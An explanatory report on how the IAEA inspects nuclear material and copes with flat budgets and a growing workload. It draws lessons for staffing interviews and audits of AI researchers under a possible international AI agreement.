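# IAEA Inspection Capacity Under Flat Budgets and What It Implies for Monitoring AI Researchers

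## IAEA inspection and the monitoring of AI researchers: basic terms

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an autonomous organisation affiliated with the United Nations and based in Vienna. It promotes civilian uses of nuclear energy and checks, through measures called safeguards, that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. Inspectors first went into the field in 1962. According to *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2024), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO) for the US Congress, the agency applied safeguards at more than 1,300 facilities and locations in 188 countries in 2022. The agency tries to limit growth in its regular budget, and much of the way inspectors work is a response to that.

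If states ever agreed to limit or test the most powerful AI systems, someone would have to check that they complied, and some proposed checks involve talking to the people who build the systems. The number of those people may grow every year while the number of inspectors does not. The IAEA has faced a similar mismatch for decades.

### What a state has to declare

Most safeguards have their legal basis in the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970. The treaty distinguishes the five states that exploded a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China) from all other parties. The other parties promise not to make or acquire such weapons and to let the IAEA verify that they comply. To allow this verification, a state concludes a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all the nuclear material in its peaceful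 activities, whether on its own territory or under its control abroad. Negotiators work from one template, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972).

Under the template, a state must first report all its nuclear material within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect. It divides its nuclear sites into "material balance areas", zones where the operator can measure the material that enters and leaves. For each zone, the state reports inventory changes month by month and sends a full balance after every physical stocktaking. It also describes each facility's layout, capacity, accounting procedures and the route material takes through it. If an unusual incident suggests that material has gone missing, the state must report it without delay.

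The balance itself works like a shop's stocktake:

material unaccounted for = (opening inventory + increases − decreases) − closing inventory

In an invented example, a fuel plant opens the year with 400 kg of nuclear material, receives 900 kg, ships 850 kg, and finds 447 kg in stock at the end. It should hold 450 kg, so 3 kg is unaccounted for. A small gap is normal in a plant that handles powders and liquids, because no scale or assay is exact. The hard part is deciding whether the 3 kg is measurement error or theft, so the template has the IAEA give the limits of accuracy along with the amount unaccounted for.

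The state and its plant operators do the counting. The template obliges each state to run a national accounting system, and it directs the IAEA to make full use of that system and avoid duplicating it. Inspectors then test the state's findings with their own measurements. Each side normally bears its own costs. These clauses largely explain how a modest inspectorate can cover so many sites, since the inspected party does most of the bookkeeping and pays for it.

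The routine does not cover ore still in mining or processing, and a state may ask the IAEA to exempt very small holdings, up to a kilogram in total of plutonium and enriched uranium. States with little or no nuclear material can also sign a small quantities protocol, which suspends part of the procedure. In mid-2025, 99 states had one, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). Thirteen of them still used an old version that suspends so much that the IAEA no longer draws any conclusion about those states.

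### What an inspector does on a visit

Most visits are routine inspections. The state gets at least 24 hours' notice for facilities with plutonium or with uranium enriched above 5 percent, and a week's notice elsewhere. The IAEA may carry out some routine inspections without notice.

The inspector usually starts by comparing the operator's records with the reports the state has sent to the IAEA. The inspector then counts the fuel assemblies, drums of powder and cylinders of uranium gas, and checks their identity against the operator's list. Counting alone would not be enough, because the IAEA (2022) glossary of safeguards terms lists dummy fuel assemblies among the ways a state might hide a theft, along with borrowing material from another plant for the length of the inspection. So the inspector also takes measurements. Some give a yes or a no, such as whether an item emits radiation in the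 expected range. For slower, more exact measurements, the inspector weighs an item, has a laboratory analyse a sample from it, and compares the result with the declared figure. Operators draw many of these samples themselves while the inspector watches and takes a duplicate.

Other tasks concern the time between visits. An inspector fixes a seal to a container or a store and checks it for tampering on the next visit. If the seal is intact, there is much less reason to measure the contents again. Cameras serve a similar purpose in rooms and ponds, and someone has to service them and review the recordings. Inspectors may also take environmental samples to look for traces of material that should not be there.

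In a routine inspection, inspectors may go only to the "strategic points" that the state and the IAEA have agreed on, and the state can object to a particular inspector. If the agency finds its information inadequate, it can seek a special inspection with wider access, but it must first consult the state.

The template permits inspectors to examine records, take measurements, check instruments, use seals and surveillance, and apply "other objective methods" that have proved technically feasible. It does not list interviews. Inspectors do talk to plant staff, and the agency can ask a state to clarify a report, but the evidence that counts comes mainly from records, materials and equipment.

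### Significant quantities

Under the template, the aim of this effort is the timely detection of diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material. Diversion means taking material out of peaceful use for weapons or for unknown purposes. A significant quantity is the approximate amount of material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be excluded. The IAEA sets it at 8 kg for plutonium and at 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, which is uranium with at least 20 percent of the isotope uranium-235. About 28 kg of uranium enriched to 90 percent contains that much uranium-235, as does 125 kg of uranium enriched to 20 percent.

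The glossary also has estimates of how long a state would need to turn each material into the metal parts of a weapon, assuming it had already built and tested everything else.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to convert into weapon parts |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal; 1–3 weeks from pure compounds; 1–3 months from spent fuel |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | As for plutonium |
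| Low enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

Low enriched uranium, the ordinary fuel of power reactors, takes longest to convert because the state would have to enrich it further. It is also bulky, since at 4 percent enrichment it takes almost 1.9 tonnes of uranium to contain 75 kg of uranium-235. Inspectors use the quantity to determine how large a loss they need to be able to notice, and the conversion time to determine how soon they need to notice it. They therefore give far more attention to a store of separated plutonium than to a store of fresh reactor fuel.

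The IAEA's significant quantities are planning numbers that include the losses a weapon-maker would suffer in conversion and manufacture. The agency warns against confusing them with critical masses. Writers often describe a significant quantity as the minimum needed for a bomb, which is incorrect according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*.

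### Declared and undeclared material

Accountancy works only on material that a state has reported. Undeclared material is material that a state was required to report but did not. A comprehensive safeguards agreement covers declared and undeclared material equally. However, the IAEA acknowledges that its system focused mainly on what states declared until the discovery of a clandestine nuclear weapons programme in Iraq, which had a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force at the time.

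Declared and undeclared material require different inspection work. For declared material, inspectors can check a sample of the items on a list and calculate the chance of missing a theft of a given size, but they have no such list of secret plants. A state can also misuse a declared facility, which falls between these two cases. The operator of a reactor under safeguards could insert undeclared uranium, irradiate it, and remove it with plutonium in it, while every item on the official inventory stayed where it should be.

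The IAEA's main legal response to the Iraqi case was the additional protocol, which a state may sign on top of its safeguards agreement. The agency's Board of Governors approved the model text in 1997. A state with a protocol in force must disclose much more, including its research and development on the nuclear fuel cycle and every stage of that cycle from uranium mines to waste (Congressional Research Service, 2017). It must also give inspectors "complementary access" to more places, generally at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already at the site for another purpose. This access is meant to be selective, and the protocol bars the IAEA from checking the new declarations mechanically, one after another. In mid-2025, by the IAEA's count, 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements also had a protocol in force.

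If a state has both instruments, the IAEA can draw what it calls the broader conclusion, a yearly finding that all nuclear material in the state remained in peaceful activities. For a state with only a comprehensive agreement, the finding covers only declared material. To reach the broader conclusion, the agency evaluates all the information it has about the state and must find no indication of diversion, of undeclared production at declared sites, or of undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country. It first reached this conclusion for a state in 1999. A lack of indications is not proof, and the IAEA does not claim absolute assurance. Still, the finding helps an agency short of inspectors because it allows them to do less at some of the state's declared facilities.

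### Monitoring the people who build AI

Baker, Kulp and colleagues apply the same division to AI in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a working paper that RAND, a US research institute, released before formal peer review. They separate checking that declared uses of large-scale computing follow the rules from checking that no undeclared uses exist, and propose six layers of verification. Three depend on hardware: security features inside AI chips, devices that tap the traffic between chips, and sensors that record data such as power use. The other three depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and the work of national intelligence agencies.

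In an AI agreement, people-based monitoring means verification through the people who do the work. Inspectors would interview researchers and engineers. Auditors might sit inside a laboratory, staff might sign attestations about what they had and had not done, and a protected channel would let them report violations. An international inspectorate would not have to staff intelligence gathering, because intelligence agencies belong to particular states. The covered workforce is everyone the agreement places under monitoring, and the coverage rate is the share of them whom inspectors interview or audit in a year. If an inspectorate can interview 500 people a year, once each, and the covered workforce is 10,000, the coverage rate is 5 percent. If the workforce doubles and the inspectorate does not grow, the rate falls to 2.5 percent.

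Whistleblower programmes and interviews need little new technology. Baker and colleagues describe the hardware layers as promising but likely to remain open to circumvention until much more research is done, whereas whistleblower programmes and interviews have precedents and could start fairly soon. The effectiveness of a whistleblower programme depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are to the violator, and that of an interview depends on whether a guilty person can lie without detection. IAEA inspectors have an easier task in that respect, since they can check a drum of uranium oxide directly instead of relying on what people tell them.

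The covered workforce could grow because more organisations hire AI researchers, or because a given capability comes to require less computing. Suppose an agreement applies to any AI system above some level of capability, and that building one takes 10,000 specialised chips for three months. If better training methods halve the requirement every year, 1,250 chips are enough three years later. Many more companies and universities can obtain 1,250 chips than 10,000, and the agreement would have to cover their staff too to keep its original meaning. Hardware checks would also become somewhat less effective, because the RAND proposal deals with projects that use thousands of chips for months, and projects would begin to fall below that size. Monitoring would then depend more on interviews and informants, at a time when there were more people to interview.

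Both halvings are illustrative. How quickly computing needs fall is an empirical question, and there are always more people who could build a system than people who try. But the mechanism has no close counterpart in nuclear safeguards. The IAEA still uses the significant quantities it first adopted, such as 8 kg for plutonium, and its workload grows when states build more plants and accumulate more material. An AI inspectorate could face similar growth along with a falling threshold.

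When the number of people to be monitored grows faster than the number of inspectors, inspectors might cover a smaller share of them, shorten each interview, or leave whole categories of people unmonitored and accept the risk. Instruments, random selection, or records that the inspected party keeps at its own expense might make up some of the loss. Experience with AI can't show which of these would happen or which substitutes would work, because no treaty puts AI researchers under international inspection and no inspectorate exists to enforce one. Any estimate of the staffing needed therefore has to rely on a precedent. The IAEA offers six decades of one, though in a field where inspectors mostly checked material.

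## Workload, inspectors and budget since the 1980s

Since the mid-1980s, the IAEA's member states have, with a few exceptions, increased its regular budget only in line with inflation. Over the same period, the amount of nuclear material and the number of facilities and states under safeguards have all grown.

### Why the workload grows

A power reactor needs fresh fuel every year or two, and its spent fuel contains plutonium and stays under safeguards. The amount of nuclear material that inspectors must verify therefore rises even in a country that builds no new facilities. The IAEA reported in its safeguards statement for 2023 that the numbers of agreements, protocols and sites, and the amount of material, had all increased in recent years, and that its funding had not kept pace. In *Safeguarding a Nuclear Energy "Boom"*, a paper for the US non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, Findlay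 (2025) uses that statement to argue that the agency already has severe deficits in managing its current workload.

Closing a reactor does little at first to reduce inspectors' workload. Safeguards continue until the operator has removed the fuel, and then at a lower level during dismantling. Italy shut its reactors after the Chernobyl accident and is only now finishing their dismantling. A closing reactor can need more inspection days for a while, because moving spent fuel into storage takes a lot of inspectors' time. By March 2023, more than 200 nuclear facilities had shut permanently.

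Findlay counts 190 reactors in non-nuclear-weapon states and India that are or could come under safeguards, with 27 more under construction. Governments have planned or proposed about 64 others, a figure he calls highly speculative. Much of the current construction is in the nuclear-weapon states, where the agency has few obligations, so a boom there would add little to its workload.

The new plants are also less familiar. Japan is building a factory for fuel that contains plutonium, and Finland and Sweden are preparing underground repositories that inspectors can never enter once operators seal them. Some small reactor designs would run without staff on site, or travel on barges and trucks. Small reactors hold less fuel, which should mean fewer inspector hours, but a remote, unstaffed one is hard to visit without warning. Findlay doesn't estimate the cost of all this, and he notes that the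 IAEA's own staff can't either.

For these reasons, the number of significant quantities under safeguards is a poor guide to how many inspectors are needed. For example, the same amount of material could go into an extension to an existing store or into a new store in another country, but inspectors would have to make an extra trip to visit the new store.

The IAEA also has to take on unplanned work. To monitor the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, it set up a separate office and staffed it mostly with people from elsewhere in the safeguards department, whom it did not permanently replace. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine, it stationed staff at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant and other Ukrainian sites. It also funds a team that stays ready to return to North Korea in case the government lets inspectors back in.

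### What the figures show

The IAEA's counts for 2023 come from Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, and those for 2024 come from the agency's own summary. The 2025 counts come from Sada El-Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, an Egyptian news article on the agency's latest annual statement. The table puts them beside the GAO's figures for 2022 and the budget figures that the following pages explain. A dash marks a missing figure.

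| Year | Budget rule | Regular budget | States | Facilities and other locations | Field work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Zero real growth | $162.8 million (whole agency) | — | — | — |
| 1999 | 0.1% real cut (proposed) | $219.3 million (whole agency) | — | — | — |
| 2022 | — | — | 188 | Over 1,300 | — |
| 2023 | Raised for inflation | — | 189 | Over 1,300 | Over 3,000 activities; over 14,000 calendar days |
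| 2024 | Zero real growth | €167.7 million (safeguards) | 190 | Over 1,300 | Over 3,000 activities |
| 2025 | Zero real growth | €442.1 million (whole agency) | 190 | Over 1,400 | Nearly 3,000 activities |
| 2026 | Zero nominal growth | €442.1 million (whole agency), of which €171.4 million for safeguards | — | — | — |

The number of sites rose in 2025, while the number of field activities fell slightly. Based on the rounded figures, activities per site fell from about 2.3 in 2024 to 2.1 in 2025, though rounding could account for some of this small drop.

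Lost access could also account for some of it. Military attacks hit several of Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025, and inspectors have not returned to those sites. In a June 2026 statement, Director General Rafael Grossi said the IAEA had stopped all field verification in Iran in February and had resumed shortly before he spoke, with a single routine inspection at the Bushehr power plant. He said the agency had been unable to verify 440 kg of highly enriched uranium for almost a year (IAEA, 2026). The count of activities measures what inspectors managed to do, so it can fall in a year when there is more to check.

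The number of states for which the IAEA has reached the broader conclusion has also stalled. It was 75 in 2024, and the EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service, gives the same number for 2025. The number of states with both agreements that were still waiting for the conclusion rose from 61 to 63. Without any new broader conclusions that year, inspectors got no further reduction in their work at declared facilities.

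Counts of visits leave out much of the work. In 2025 the agency maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras, verified more than 24,000 seals, collected nearly 1,000 samples and bought more than 2,800 satellite images, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). (Xinhua took these numbers from a video the IAEA showed at the symposium, and gives 191 states instead of 190.) Staff in Vienna have to review the recordings and study the images. Findlay reports that the number of samples rose by 15 percent between the two-year budget periods 2018–2019 and 2020–2021, and that the agency expects the number of environmental samples to keep rising.

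### Inspectors and their days

The unit for counting field days has changed, which complicates long-term comparisons. The IAEA's older measure is the person-day of inspection, a day on which one inspector has access to a facility for up to eight hours. The 14,000 days reported for 2023 are calendar days in the field, which include travel and rest. An inspector who flies out on Monday, inspects a plant on Tuesday and Wednesday, and flies home on Thursday adds two person-days of inspection and four calendar days. Joining an older series in person-days to a recent one in calendar days would therefore create a false appearance of growth.

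Calendar days can also increase without any extra inspection. In 2021, inspectors spent 2,136 days in COVID-19 quarantine, over 14 percent of that year's total.

The number of inspectors who share this work is harder to establish. *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources*, a September 2026 column in The Korea Times by two former Australian officials, John Tilemann and John Carlson, puts it at some 800. That looks too high, and probably covers the whole Department of Safeguards, including analysts, technicians and managers. Divided among 800 inspectors, the 14,000 calendar days of 2023 would come to only 17 or 18 days each, including travel. With 300 inspectors, a round number chosen for illustration, the average would be about 47 days.

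Many of the IAEA's 800 inspectors rarely or never visit a site, but the agency couldn't do without them. A planner who used the IAEA as a staffing benchmark and divided its 1,400 sites by 800 inspectors would get fewer than two sites per inspector and wrongly conclude that the agency is generously staffed.

### Zero real growth

Under zero real growth, a budget rises only with inflation. Under zero nominal growth, it stays the same in euros each year, so it buys less whenever prices rise.

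An inspectorate's real funding per unit of work can fall without anyone deciding to cut its budget. If its workload grew by 2 percent a year, it would have 22 percent more to do after ten years. Under zero real growth, it would then have 18 percent less real funding per unit of work. Under zero nominal growth, with prices rising by 3 percent a year, it would have 39 percent less.

The rule was a reaction to the 1970s, when the IAEA expanded quickly because dozens of states had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and needed safeguards agreements. Some member states feared that the agency would grow too large. In 1985 the Geneva Group, a club of the largest contributors to the United Nations system, recommended zero real growth, but the idea was older. According to the IAEA record of a 1980 committee meeting, Zaire's delegate complained that the safeguards budget was growing quickly even though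 the Secretariat, the agency's permanent staff, had promised a zero-growth budget for 1981. *Zero-Real Growth Budgets and External Support* (Kessler, 1989), written from the US State Department, dates the policy to the early 1980s.

Kessler also writes that the rule at first left some room for growth in safeguards, because through the mid-1980s the agency found efficiencies and dropped low-priority programmes. But by 1989 the safeguards budget had gone several years without any gain in purchasing power, and Kessler expected none in the years ahead, although the amount of material and the number of facilities would keep increasing.

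The IAEA's 1989 General Conference adopted a 1990 budget of $162.8 million, with zero real growth, according to *IAEA General Conference deals with nuclear safety, environmental issues*. For 1999 the Secretariat proposed $219.3 million, 0.1 percent less than in 1998 after inflation. That was 35 percent more in dollars than the 1990 budget, but given the zero-growth rule, most of the increase presumably came from inflation and exchange rates. These totals cover the whole agency. According to Findlay, safeguards have taken 37 to 40 percent of the regular budget since at least 2000, and the same share of the 1999 proposal would be roughly $81 million to $88 million.

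The rule had exceptions. The budget rose faster than inflation after the Chernobyl accident of 1986, and in 2003 member states agreed to another real increase, mainly for safeguards. After each increase, the rule applied again from the higher level. Findlay describes such boosts as occasional and one-off, so the agency could not have planned on them.

### The squeeze after 2019

Between 2019 and 2023 the safeguards budget grew by 12.5 percent while euro area prices rose by 17.6 percent, so the budget bought about 4 percent less at the end of the period than at the start. Zero real growth therefore protected the agency only partly from inflation, and the loss would have been larger if member states had not revised the 2023 budget upwards.

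The IAEA again kept to zero real growth in its 2025 budget (*The Agency's Budget Update for 2025*). The Secretariat proposed the same for 2026 and 2027, but member states agreed on zero nominal growth (*The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027*, 2025). The agency estimates the effect at 3.8 percent a year, or €51.0 million over the two years.

Missing a 3.8 percent adjustment on a total budget of €442.1 million leaves the agency €16.8 million short in 2026. In 2027 it misses two years' adjustments, or about €34.2 million, for a two-year total of €51.0 million. By 2027 the budget will buy around 7 percent less than in 2025.

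If the 2024 and 2025 increases exactly matched inflation, and if the agency's forecast of 3.8 percent is right, the 2027 safeguards budget will buy about 11 percent less than the 2019 budget did. This rough estimate combines the two periods and mixes two different measures of prices, so the true number could easily be a few points higher or lower.

In the safeguards programme alone, the loss is 3.8 percent of €171.4 million, or €6.5 million, in the first year and about €13.3 million in the second. If an inspector cost €200,000 a year including travel (an invented figure), that would equal the cost of 32 inspectors in 2026 and 66 in 2027. Instead of cutting inspectors, the agency could buy fewer cameras or put off computer upgrades.

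Efficiency savings cover less than a tenth of the €51.0 million gap. For 2026 and 2027, the IAEA identified €4.4 million in lasting savings across the whole agency.

### Voluntary money, equipment and lent staff

For decades the IAEA has filled some of the gap with extrabudgetary contributions. Twenty-three states and the European Union run support programmes for safeguards, mostly giving help in kind rather than cash. They lend equipment, do research in their national laboratories, and open their facilities so that the agency can train inspectors and test instruments. They also send specialists whose salaries the donor government pays, known as cost-free experts, and younger staff on similar terms, known as junior professional officers.

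Findlay lists fifteen safeguards activities, excluding Iran, North Korea and the nuclear-weapon states, that the 2025 regular budget left wholly or partly unfunded. Together they come to about €34.8 million, a fifth of the annual safeguards budget. The largest items are €10.3 million for instruments and related services and €5.7 million for information technology updates. The smaller ones include inspector training, strategic planning and disaster recovery, which most organisations would pay for out of their ordinary income.

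Donors do usually come forward. In 2023 the agency spent €28.4 million of voluntary contributions on safeguards, 9 percent more than in 2022, mostly because of the extra costs of working in Ukraine. Total voluntary contributions to the agency rose from €242.4 million in 2022 to €280.3 million in 2023. Findlay finds it unclear whether such sums will continue and calls the arrangement precarious.

Safeguards inspectors are the main expense that voluntary contributions can't cover. Inspections are a core task under the agency's statute and its agreements with states, and the agency must pay for them from the regular budget. It can't fund regular posts in the safeguards department with voluntary contributions or fill them with cost-free experts. When the regular budget loses value, the agency leaves vacant posts unfilled to save money, and Findlay reports that it has had to do this increasingly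 often.

Paying inspectors only from dues that every member owes helps keep them credible to the states they inspect, since a government might reasonably object to an inspector on a rival's payroll. In their Korea Times column, Tilemann and Carlson warn that voluntary funding in general can give donors too much influence over the agency's priorities. But the rule also means that one enthusiastic donor can't make up a shortfall in the inspectorate's budget when other members want to save money.

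The division between work funded by the regular budget and work that depends on voluntary support is not perfectly sharp. Voluntary contributions once paid for much of the monitoring under the Iran deal, which went beyond an ordinary safeguards agreement, but most of that cost has since moved to the regular budget. At headquarters, the section that designs safeguards approaches for new types of reactor has had trouble filling its regular posts and relies instead on cost-free experts, who are on loan to the agency. They keep the work going, but they take their expertise with them when their loans end.

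Freezing posts is especially risky when many staff are about to leave. The GAO warned in 2005 that a large number of inspectors and safeguards managers would retire within five years. A freeze leaves retirees' posts empty even when the agency needs them filled, so the losses fall on whichever teams have the oldest staff. Training a replacement takes time, and the training budget depends partly on donors.

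The IAEA also pays for retired staff's health insurance, but it sets no money aside and covers the bills as they come in. This obligation alone makes up half of the agency's total liabilities. Findlay argues that a special contribution to pay it down would relieve the regular budget for every programme, including safeguards. The agency's auditors have raised the problem for years, and member states have mostly ignored it.

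An AI inspectorate would probably benefit less from gifts in kind than the IAEA does, because nearly all the cost of people-based monitoring would be the salaries of interviewers and auditors. If it adopted the IAEA's rule against voluntary funding of inspectors, donations could cover little of its budget.

### Dues that arrive late

Member states don't always pay their share of the agency's approved budget on time. In 2023 the agency ran short of cash, largely because the United States and China had not paid their annual dues. Several members then paid what they owed and also paid in advance for 2024, and the agency recovered.

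The problem returned in late 2025. AllMind, a news aggregator, reported that overdue contributions were about €135 million, or 30 percent of a year's regular budget, and that the payroll was at risk. It also reported that voluntary contributions were up by 31 percent. An aggregator is a weak source for either number, but the combination is plausible because donors can give generously to the projects they prefer while the fund that pays inspectors runs out of money.

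In June 2026 Grossi warned that the agency could not meet its legal obligations unless significant payments arrived soon, according to a column in The Korea Times. The United States and China together owe 45 percent of the annual dues. The column's figure of roughly $250 million must be close to the two countries' share rather than the whole budget, since 45 percent of the €442.1 million budget is about €199 million.

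With a flat budget, managers at least know a year ahead how much the agency can spend. When dues arrive months late, they have to postpone or cancel planned work, and a payment in December can't make up for an inspection missed in the spring. The only penalty for not paying is the loss of voting rights, which applies only once a member is more than two years behind, so a large contributor can pay late every year without penalty.

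Tilemann and Carlson call the delays bullying. Grossi has been more diplomatic. TASS's *UN needs to rebuild trust with major donors* reports his remarks in August 2026 about the wider United Nations. He said that paying assessed contributions was an obligation, but that Washington's decision to withhold or delay them was not illogical, since it was unhappy with how the institution was developing. He added that other large donors privately agreed with much of this. He was then a candidate for UN Secretary-General, which may explain his tone.

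### Restraint or growth

The donors originally argued that an organisation that has to absorb its own cost increases will look harder for savings. According to the IAEA record of the 1985 General Conference, the delegate of the United States, the agency's largest contributor, called for "maximum absorption" of inflation and exchange-rate costs within a flat budget. But he also welcomed the high priority given to safeguards and was still concerned about their adequacy.

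The argument had some merit. Kessler's account shows that the first years of budget restraint pushed the agency to drop less important work and protect safeguards. According to the news agency Inter Press Service, a UN panel called the IAEA an "extraordinary bargain" in 2004, and the US government's budget office gave it a perfect score for value for money in 2006. Such praise is awkward for an agency that wants more money, because it suggests that the agency is managing well on what it has.

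In 2009 Olli Heinonen, then the IAEA's head of safeguards, sought new money at a briefing, most prominently for the laboratory that analyses samples. According to a US diplomatic cable published by WikiLeaks, the Germans replied that it was hard to argue for an increase when his department had not spent its whole budget the year before. Heinonen dismissed this, saying that the agency couldn't "win tomorrow's war with yesterday's tools". The Americans supported him by then, but the cable's author worried about persuading even close friends to give up zero real growth. The German objection no longer applies, because the agency spent its entire safeguards budget in 2023 and had done so for years.

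The Secretariat has long warned that savings were running out. In June 1998, Director General Mohamed ElBaradei told the Board that the agency was nearing the point where it could save little more, in a speech published by the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament organisation. Donors could fairly respond that the agency kept operating for another 27 years and still drew safeguards conclusions for 179 of 190 states in 2025. The other 11 had an outdated small quantities protocol, which more money would not have fixed.

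The agency managed its growing workload because member states approved a real budget increase five years after ElBaradei's speech, donors covered work that the regular budget no longer reached, and changes in inspection planning saved some field days. The number of conclusions the agency reaches is a poor measure of how thoroughly inspectors looked. Mayhew and Kirsten (2023), in *Navigating the IAEA Budget Process*, a guide from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, conclude that the budget is not growing in line with what member states ask of the agency. The Secretariat's case for more money is stronger than it was in 1998, because the budget is now losing buying power as well as failing to keep up with the workload. Even so, the Secretariat had proposed only zero real growth for 2026, which would not cover more work.

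Donors also have a reason unrelated to efficiency to prefer voluntary funding. They can choose which project a voluntary contribution pays for, but paying more in dues gives them no special say over how the agency spends the money. According to Tilemann and Carlson, some governments insisted on lower budgets regardless of the real costs, then offered extra money for the programmes they considered vital.

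Safeguards also compete for funding with technical cooperation, the IAEA programme that helps developing countries use nuclear technology in medicine, farming and energy. Many developing countries have little nuclear material and see safeguards as a service to richer states. In 1980, Zaire's delegate objected that safeguards took the "lion's share" of the budget. Developing countries have long demanded that any increase for safeguards come with a roughly proportionate increase for technical cooperation.

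Linking increases in safeguards funding to increases in technical cooperation funding makes each additional inspector more expensive. Suppose donors raised the safeguards budget by 10 percent, or €17.1 million. The agency expects €92.1 million in core funding for technical cooperation projects in 2026, so a matching 10 percent increase would add €9.2 million and bring the total to €26.3 million. Negotiators settle the actual terms case by case, and the two increases need not match exactly, but a state that cares only about inspections would still have to pay for something else as well.

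Moving money from other departments is no easier. The budget goes through a committee, the Board and then the General Conference, and each department has supporters in those bodies. The Safeguards department already receives the largest share, so delegates tend to think it is well funded.

The divide may narrow. Until recently, many developing countries were partly exempt from the safeguards part of their dues, an arrangement known as shielding. Member states began to phase it out in 2006, ended it in 2023 for all but the least developed countries, and will end it for the rest in 2031. Egypt, Ghana, Kenya and several other African states are also interested in nuclear power, which might make them keener on inspections, though Findlay thinks any such change will come too late for the agency's present needs.

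He has also suggested that countries new to nuclear power, and the companies that build and run their reactors, contribute to a fund for the first safeguards in those countries. The idea is appealing because those who create the work would help pay for it. But the contributions would be voluntary, so under the present rules they still couldn't pay for an inspector.

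## Inspection days and sample sizes at a facility

The IAEA's workload at a facility depends mainly on how many days inspectors spend there and how many items they check. The agency has one formula for the legal maximum number of days and another for the smallest sample of items that would probably expose a theft. When a plant grows, the two formulas imply different increases in inspectors' work.

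### The ceiling on inspection days

*INFCIRC/153 (Corrected)*, the IAEA's template for comprehensive safeguards agreements, limits how much routine inspection a state has to accept. The agency must keep these inspections to the minimum needed for effective safeguards and use its inspectors as economically as it can. The document also sets numerical ceilings, which depend on the type of facility and often on how much nuclear material it handles.

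The unit here is the effective kilogram, which counts material more heavily the closer it is to weapons use. A kilogram of plutonium is one effective kilogram. For uranium enriched to 1 percent or more, the number of effective kilograms is the weight in kilograms times the square of the enrichment as a fraction, so 100 kg at 90 percent enrichment is 81 effective kilograms and 100 kg at 4 percent is 0.16. Natural uranium counts for a ten-thousandth of its weight. In the table, E is the plant's inventory or yearly throughput in effective kilograms, whichever is greater.

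| Facility | Most routine inspection allowed in a year |
|---|---|
| Any facility with up to 5 effective kilograms | One inspection |
| Reactor or sealed store | 50 person-days |
| Other plant with plutonium, or with uranium enriched above 5 percent | 30 × √E person-days, with a minimum ceiling of 450 |
| Any other facility | 100 + 0.4 × √E person-days |

The template gives the fixed amounts in person-years of 300 days, so a reactor's 50 days are listed as a sixth of a person-year. No inspector could work 300 days a year at nuclear sites. An inspector with weekends off and 30 days of leave has about 230 working days, and travel and paperwork take up many of those.

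A plutonium processing plant with an E of 400 has a ceiling of 600 person-days a year (30 times the square root of 400), which would keep two inspectors on site for 300 days. If the plant grows to an E of 1,600, the ceiling rises to 1,200 person-days, so quadrupling the material only doubles the ceiling.

Now suppose the industry expands by building more plants. Ten separate plants with an E of 400 have a combined ceiling of 6,000 days, while a single plant with an E of 4,000 has a ceiling of about 1,900. In general, splitting one plant into k equal plants multiplies the ceiling by the square root of k:

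k × 30 × √(E/k) = √k × 30 × √E

Growth at one plant therefore raises the ceiling on inspection days less than spreading the same material across several plants. The 450-day minimum widens the gap, because it applies to every plant with an E below 225. Ten plants with an E of 40 each have a combined ceiling of 4,500 days, compared with 600 for one plant that holds the same material.

The pattern is more extreme at plants that handle only low enriched uranium. A factory that makes 1,000 tonnes of reactor fuel a year at 4 percent enrichment has an E of 1,600 and a ceiling of 116 days. A factory ten times as large would have a ceiling of 151 days. Most of the allowance is the same whatever the factory's size.

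The ceiling on inspection days for a reactor doesn't depend on its size. Ten small reactors have a combined ceiling of 500 days, while one large reactor with the same total amount of fuel has a ceiling of 50. The wording seems to set a total for all the reactors and sealed stores in a state, which would give the agency some freedom to spend more days at one than at another. A state that thinks the agency is concentrating unduly on particular facilities can ask for consultations.

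These numbers are the most that a state must accept, and the IAEA uses much less. At 50 person-days each, the 190 reactors in Findlay's count would alone take 9,500 person-days a year, whereas the roughly 14,000 calendar days of 2023 had to cover sites of every kind as well as travel. Staff and money therefore seem to limit inspections well before the law does. Planners can still use the square roots to see how negotiators expected effort to grow with the size of a plant.

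Below the ceiling, the actual effort depends on criteria in the template, including the form of the material, the quality of the state's own accounting system, the state's nuclear trade with other countries, and technical progress such as the use of random sampling.

### How often inspectors return

The IAEA decides when inspectors should come based on its timeliness goals, not the ceilings. These goals are targets for how soon it would notice that a significant quantity had gone missing.

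Between 1988 and 1995, the IAEA developed the Safeguards Criteria, a set of rules for each type of facility. The inspection goal under these rules had two parts, according to the agency's glossary. The quantity part was to be able to conclude that nobody had diverted a significant quantity between one physical stocktaking and the next. The timeliness part dealt with sudden diversion. A yearly check has some chance of exposing an operator who removes a little plutonium every week before they have collected 8 kg, since that may take most of a year. But an operator who removes 8 kg in one night could turn it into weapon parts long before a yearly check.

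The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month. In 2025, Israeli and American attacks on Iranian nuclear sites stopped inspections. On 30 July, 47 days after the first attack, the agency wrote to Iran that a check of its highly enriched uranium was overdue under the one-month goal, according to its report to the Board, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). Inspectors could not verify 440 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 percent. At 60 percent, it would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities.

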